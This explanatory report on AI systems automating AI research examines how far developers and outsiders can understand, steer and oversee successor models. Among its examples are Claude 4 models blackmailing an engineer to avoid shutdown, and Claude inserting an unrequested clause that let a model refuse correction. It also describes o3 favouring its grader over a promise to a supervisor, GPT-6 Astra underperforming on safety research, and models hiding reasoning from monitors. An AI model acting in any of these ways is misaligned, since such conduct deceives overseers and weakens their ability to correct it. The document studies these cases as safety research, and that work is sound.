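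Bodkin and colleagues reply that they mainly want to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and that auditors can look for rarer problems by following warning signs, such as a team whose output rises while its review comments fall. This approach is reasonable for most code, but one misunderstood change to a grader could affect an entire successor model. A company could audit every major change to its graders and a sample of its other changes.

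A harder objection to answer is that people have always relied on tools they don't fully understand. Lin and colleagues reply that handing over a task is different from giving up the ability to govern it, and they don't expect programmers to memorise syntax. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) adds that a group can understand something collectively if its members know who understands what and can combine their knowledge. An engineer who doesn't understand a compiler can usually find someone who does, but there may be nobody who understands code that an agent wrote and no one read.

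Still, requiring staff to know in depth how code behaves could become excessive if agents' code ever became as dependable as a compiler's output. Results from He and colleagues suggest that people can already leave some routine code to automated review without an obvious loss of quality. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the requirement until a company can make a strong, evidence-based case that its system is safe without human oversight.

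The audits have no track record yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab's staff 150 hours. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. The organisers could find out by having a few volunteer teams present agent-written work they had never read, without telling the auditors which teams these were.

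## How well developers can read and steer their own training process

A team can pass a comprehension audit without being able to predict how its work will change a model. Auditors would expect only limited knowledge of the model's internal workings, and reading the code does not reveal what training will produce. Being unable to predict the results of training limits people's influence over a successor model. Developers can test their understanding by changing the training and checking whether the model changes as they intended. They can also read what the model writes while it works, or examine its internal activity.

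### Models that write training data and grade the results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how people at Anthropic designed a process in which Claude wrote one set of training examples for a new model. In these examples, Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. Claude starts from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act and why. It drafts a user's question, reviews and improves it, and drafts an answer. It then rewrites the answer to follow the constitution more closely.

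When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final rewrite, the resulting model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%. Skipping the review of the questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The answers showed acceptable conduct with or without the rewrite, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have missed the difference.

An AI that writes training documents may also depart from its instructions. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) recounts how Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that let a model decline a change it found abhorrent. After training, the model still never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique worked for every other belief Lundqvist tried. When pressed, Claude admitted that nobody had requested the clause.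 Lundqvist caught the problem only because a test happened to cover it. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may not fully explain the result.

Developers also use models to choose which examples to keep. Anthropic filtered one dataset with its preference model, a grader that scores answers during training, and got worse results than with an AI judge that looked for misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations. Inc. Russia reports that leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that errors missed by AI checkers could affect later generations of models.

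Even if every dataset and grader worked well alone, their combined effect could surprise the people who chose them. Forty datasets and graders form 780 pairs, far more than anyone could test separately in large training runs. In fictional tests, for example, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the tests put them in the role of an agent with access to email. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

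### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data closely may not be enough either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes acquired the obsession and showed it even when nobody had asked for its favourite animal.

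For the trait to pass from teacher to student, the two models had to share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for cases in which the teacher gets its trait from training. Training moves the teacher's weights (the numbers that determine how a network responds) slightly in one direction. A student that starts with the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher tends to move in a similar direction, whatever the subject of the text. Companies often train a model on the output of a close relative, so a fault could pass between generations without appearing in any document that people might review.

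Other researchers later found the effect in a small Gemma model from Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* then attributed it to LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest fixed. If so, developers who update all of a model's weights face less risk. But outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains some of Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results, because those came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI does not say how the service trains models. If it does, a decision made to save money would also have allowed hidden traits to pass from one model to another.

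### Whether training changes work as intended

Developers can test their influence over a successor most directly by trying to steer it. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tried to remove the misconduct seen in Claude 4 by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training. They measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

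| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right behaviour had little effect, but training on examples that also gave good reasons had a large one. The advice dataset, in which the AI faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools, worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audits. Such training can therefore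 leave developers worse off, because the test no longer detects a fault that is still there.

In other experiments, Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

skybrian, in *Teaching Claude why*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test. For Haiku 4.5 itself this is weak evidence of successful steering, because Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas resembling the test. It did the same with Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

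The difference between familiar and unfamiliar situations suggests a measure:

transfer = fractional fall in misbehaviour in unfamiliar tests / fractional fall in tests like the training data

Suppose a change cuts misbehaviour from 20% to 2% in familiar tests and from 10% to 9% in unfamiliar ones. These are relative falls of 90% and 10%, so transfer is 10/90, or 0.11. A value near 1 would mean that the developers had changed how the model behaves in general, as far as the tests could show.

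Seven months after these results, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less hopeful account. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues described the methods that worked best after many attempts, which is weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. They also worked mainly with models from 2025, and they cautioned that safety data might generalise less well in future because companies were rapidly expanding and changing the rest of reinforcement learning.

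Anthropic's staff found signs that they had only partly succeeded. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently depending on whether it was asked what Claude believed or what it believed itself. The staff also could not fully explain why documents taught the constitution better than conversations did. They could steer the model in important respects by trying many approaches and keeping what worked, but they could not yet reliably predict which approaches would work.

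### When the model follows its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to aim for the grader's reward instead of doing what its developers want. Nobody can tell which it has learned while the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents instead of a simpler prompt stating these preferences because a capable model might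 have recognised the prompt as a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | About 70 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the later version, they are 6.7 (0.87/0.13) in one case and 0.1 (0.09/0.91) in the other. The model's belief about its grader therefore changed the odds about 70-fold late in training, compared with twofold earlier.

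Højmark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, little changed. To check the method, they tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time.

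Some versions also wrote openly about gaming their graders, so the result doesn't depend only on invented documents. But o3 is an old model by late 2026, and safety training might have weakened the tendency.

A model that follows its grader is easy to steer in one sense, because developers can change its behaviour by changing what the grader rewards. But if they find a fault and train against it, the model may learn only that this grader penalises the fault, and behave differently when it predicts that it won't be graded. Developers who use an AI model as the grader also depend on that model's standards. They may publish careful principles and still get a successor shaped by whatever the grader scores highly.

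### What models no longer write down

Visible reasoning gives developers another way to test whether they understand what training has produced. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

One way to track how much reasoning a model can do unseen is to measure how hard a problem it can solve without writing down any working. In tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The previous best was about six minutes on the same scale, which estimates the difficulty of the problems. The results mean that much more thinking can now take place without leaving text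 to read, though they do not prove that a model can plan misconduct silently. Lindsey reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, so the trend covers all three leading companies.

Researchers also measure how well a model can follow instructions to alter its written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. In March 2026, thirteen models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, and OpenAI called the low scores good news. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 60.9% on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The ability does not show an intention to deceive. In some of OpenAI's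 tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, Inc. Russia reports.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these changes to particular stages of training. Models solve harder problems without written reasoning when the pretrained network has lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next piece of text. Some changes to the network's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

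Lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so a company cannot avoid the first effect without giving up some of the improvement it wants. The finding about model-written text is also worrying, because companies use more of it as they automate research. Developers have some choice, though. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and Inc. Russia reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. A company that chooses the smaller model for its readable reasoning will need more compute for each answer.

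AISI had expected some of this decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI also found that recent models got past monitors more often than earlier ones in simulated tests, although it still considers monitoring useful.

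GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research shows that developers can miss a new fault even when they read a model's reasoning. On OpenAI's matched coding tasks, Astra scored about 10% on a hidden checklist for safety research and 16% for capabilities research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, according to Zvi. Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way, so the fault appeared between one generation and the next without anyone intending it.

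### Reading the activity inside a model

Developers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it works. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a network with three neurons whose average activations are (0.8, 0, 0.35) when it processes text about cats. To check whether new text is about cats, a researcher can multiply its activations by these numbers and add the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) give 0.70, which suggests the text is about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) give only 0.15.

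Researchers once hoped to explain whole networks. By 2025 many had lost confidence in the main approach. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and neurons that seemed to represent one idea also responded to unrelated text. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their Google DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later and now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

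The most promising interpretability tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that these tools are improving and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. They could partly make up for the loss of visible reasoning, and non-specialists can read their output, though fluent output may still be wrong. Developers could test a translation tool on models with a planted aim, much as Højmark and colleagues did to test their own method, and measure how often the tool reveals that aim to people who have not been told about it.

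Researchers have already found things in models' internal activity that the written reasoning left out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and that the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the activity associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is closer to an explanation than a probe reading is, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

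Finding a known danger takes much less understanding than predicting what a new training recipe will do. So these tools may help people catch and correct faults for some time before the tools make training predictable.

### Comparing predictions with results

A company could measure how well it understands its training by recording what researchers expect each change to do and comparing that with what happens. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* does this on a small scale. Its framework covers training that rewards both a model's written reasoning and its final output. If writing highly rated reasoning also helps the model reach a correct answer, training should keep the reasoning useful to a monitor. Experiments with code backdoors and sequences of coin flips largely matched the framework's predictions.

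Researchers could do the same for larger changes to a training recipe. In the invented example below, a model misbehaves in 20% of unfamiliar situations before each change, and researchers predict the rate afterwards. The last two columns give the size, in percentage points, of their error and of the error made by someone who assumed nothing would change.

| Training change (invented) | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Researchers' error | Error if assuming no change |
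|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples of good conduct | 8% | 17% | 9 | 3 |
| Documents explaining the principles | 12% | 13% | 1 | 7 |
| A stricter grader | 10% | 22% | 12 | 2 |
| Average | | | 7.3 | 4.0 |

A simple score for the researchers is

1 − (their average error / average error if assuming no change)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that training has no effect. Here it is 1 − 7.3/4.0, or about −0.8. Two of the three changes reduced misbehaviour, so a report that counted only successes would look fairly good, even though the researchers understood their training poorly.

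Researchers would need to make these predictions before the run and without AI help, while a model made its own. If the model's predictions improved from one generation to the next and the researchers' did not, people would increasingly depend on the model's advice to steer its successor. The company should also report how large the changes were, since researchers could raise their score by making only small and familiar ones.

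OpenAI already has some of the necessary data. *How we measure alignment* describes tests that OpenAI repeats across model generations and signs of misalignment that it tracks throughout reinforcement learning. It also reports that models that often reason about how someone is testing them respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each one would misbehave.

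*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released tests of how well visible reasoning can be monitored, along with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Developers could run the same tests on each generation of models, but so far none publishes the full set of indicators that *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends.

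The test for following the grader would be worth repeating several times during each training run. It requires only brief additional training on copies of the model, and it can show a growing dependence on the grader while the model still behaves well and developers still have time to change the rest of the run.

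## What people outside the companies can see

A company could understand and steer its own training well while governments and the public knew nothing about it. Outsiders can act only on what they learn, so their influence needs its own indicators.

| What outsiders need to know | Why it matters | Main public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable unreleased models are | The model that helps build a successor may be stronger than any the public can test | METR's assessments |
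| How much research the models do | It shows where people still make the decisions | Anthropic's index and OpenAI's two reports |
| Incidents and near misses | They show how models behave and whether monitors work | Voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI's six in September |
| How companies produce training data and grades | These shape the successor's conduct | Papers on selected methods, such as *Teaching Claude Why* |

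Nearly all of this evidence exists because a company chose to publish it or to give METR access. Outsiders without such access can reach different conclusions. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence on acceleration in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Three months later METR, which had scores for unreleased models, found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. Epoch AI tracks the whole industry, so both results can be right. But in August a legislator would have had only Anthropic's own claims as evidence of the acceleration.

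### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, they collected public information themselves, with some help from AI agents.

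The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Changes in method explain part of both swings. Companies submitted their own reports for the first time in 2024 and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, because scores also dropped at several companies that were scored in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

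IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it does not make frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Companies disclosed less about training data and training compute than about most other areas. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high benchmark score comes from training on the answers.

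None of the 100 indicators covers how much a company uses its models in its own research. The closest ones cover synthetic data (training text that models write) and how a company divides its compute among teams. The "internal products and services" indicator covers products the company builds on the model. Wan and colleagues also score companies on their flagship models, so a company could get full marks while a stronger, unreleased model did most of its research. They could fix this by adding a few indicators, such as the benchmark scores of the best internal model and the names of the models that graded the flagship during training.

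### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November assessment shows that an outsider can learn much more about an AI company than it may publish. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi, the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

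Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. Others going faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable because a competitor who knew which uses of AI had helped most could adopt them without repeating Anthropic's experiments. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Commercial and safety concerns would justify many of the same redactions, and readers cannot tell which one decided a particular case.

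METR acknowledges that its report does not provide what it calls transparency of evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. According to the German text at uncutnews.ch, the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. The missing evidence matters most for the analysis of bottlenecks, where METR's own view changed several times. Outside economists might have found a mistake in that analysis if they could have read it.

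Earlier reviews handled secrecy differently. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR found the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026 METR reviewed a report that relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. These reviews covered different subjects, so they do not establish a trend. METR could make future reviews comparable by always publishing the share of its key evidence that readers can see and the share of redactions it considers justified. It would also need to report how much access the company gave, because a review done without access to non-public material would have no redactions to count.

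### When the private evidence is more worrying

On 20 October METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

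The review also showed that redactions can change a conclusion. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to discover the mistake.

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of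 acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Reporting an estimate of 1.97 only as "not yet" above two hides the uncertainty. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance but not make it negligible. A company could avoid the problem by publishing the estimate and its range, which would reveal little about how it achieved the speed-up.

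In both cases, the private evidence was more worrying than the public evidence. But both cases concern Anthropic, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic gave METR access. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for a company that keeps all its evidence private.

The reviews also arrived late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

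### A request from Parliament

Companies could show sensitive evidence to governments without publishing it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business, science and technology, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and requested the full version. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December in a reply titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

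Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that reasons for keeping information from competitors don't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea.

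Byrne's request addresses most of Anthropic's stated objection, but each additional copy of the report increases the risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The committee could reduce the risk by reading the report on Anthropic's premises, with technical advice from AISI. The public would then have a second opinion but still could not check the evidence.

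AISI cannot demand such access today. Its work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains in its account of a report by Byrne's committee. The committee found ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal powers to access models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and insufficient controls on models that companies use internally. It wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims.

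### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes furthest in covering companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the internal risks. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company can comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI, or how much faster that research has become.

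New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires companies to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. It does not require figures on research automation either.

The European Union's AI Act has a gap where such figures would matter, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they assess its risks, and to report to the EU's AI Office. But that ability is different from how much research a company has handed to the model. None of these laws would therefore have produced Anthropic's 26% figure or METR's estimate.

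### Proposals for regular reporting

OpenAI has called for mandatory reporting on AI-driven acceleration. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes a figure invites criticism that its silent competitors avoid. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage. Lawmakers would have to set the definitions, though, since even OpenAI counted agents' work in different units in its two reports.

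Fist and colleagues recommend that companies and industry bodies publicly share information on trends and risks in automated research. They also recommend that Congress pass a law on how companies disclose their management of those risks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify how their models should behave. Their think tank favours steps that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than many fear, and reporting meets that test because it does not slow research.

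A government can make little use of reports if it has too few people to read them. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the US government's AI institute at least $84 million a year. The institute gets about $10 million, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. They could follow a model from early training onward, instead of studying it for 11 weeks and reporting after its successors exist. McCandlish describes the plan as separate from METR's assessment but sees that assessment as a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. If Anthropic kept the redaction rights it had over METR's report, the public might know little more than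 before, even though the evaluators would know much more.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free access to their models. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic without losing that access. An evaluator with less funding might be more cautious. A law guaranteeing access would protect both kinds of evaluator.

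### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees are often the first to know that a published account is misleading. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a 2025 paper they led, Korbak and Balesni had asked developers to preserve visible reasoning.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the same report. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR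 was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has not shut METR out completely. Thirteen days after the dismissals became public, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, remaining staff who are unsure what they are allowed to share may become less willing to speak to evaluators.

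Some employees go to journalists instead. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* recounts a November Axios story that cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at the two companies. Some of the models had reportedly hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Anonymous accounts can alert the public to a problem, but readers cannot use them to judge how common it is or how it changes from month to month.

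Legal protection would make more reliable disclosures possible. California's law protects employees who take serious safety concerns to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not those who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

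## Thresholds for acting, and a training pause that happened

Whistleblower protection and outside evaluators get information to people who could act on it. To make action more likely, a company or government can turn an indicator into a rule. The rule needs a quantity to measure, a threshold value, someone to decide whether development has reached that value, and an action to take if it has. The fourteen measures from Chan and colleagues supply only the quantity.

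OpenAI adopted a complete rule in the summer of 2026, though it covers individual activities rather than the pace of research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a violation occurred.

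A rule about the pace of research needs a similar provision because estimates of that pace are uncertain. Suppose a company promises to act once its progress has doubled in speed. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule uses the best estimate, a company with those figures can continue. If the company must be confident that the true figure is below two, it has to act now. If it may wait until it is confident that the figure is above two, it could continue for much longer.

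### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Developers also use the frameworks to explain how test results affect their decisions about developing or releasing a model.

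The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong "mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months it lets OpenAI make generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer closely follows the wording of the "High" level.

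The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI use. The other is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, within one year. A threefold speed-up would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not the fivefold threshold in OpenAI's framework, although the two companies measure from different starting points. Google uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, so its managers have more freedom to decide whether the company has reached that level.

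All of these thresholds describe what models can do or how fast research goes. They would not trigger if people reviewed a smaller share of the code or researchers became worse at predicting the results of training, so a company could lose much of its influence over a successor model without reaching any of them.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra compared METR's November report with Anthropic's policy. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Cotra wrote that it "looks like" Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

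The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, around when public progress on Epoch AI's index almost doubled in speed. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, they are now improving three to four times as fast as before the 2024 speed-up. This supports Cotra's reading, though only roughly, because Anthropic's 2025 definition measured progress in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) rather than in index points.

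It also matters whether the rule counts all acceleration or only the part AI causes. Much of the speed-up in 2024 came from reasoning models, which people developed. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. AI would then multiply the rate by 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6, which is less than a doubling.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written about the risk in other terms. At the end of November he wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successor but could not yet do so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Building a successor is a much higher standard than doubling the pace of research. Amodei has also written, in a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, that AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build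 the next generation. "Drastically" is hard to distinguish from "dramatic". But Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed its threshold, and the public cannot read most of the evidence that METR found informative.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

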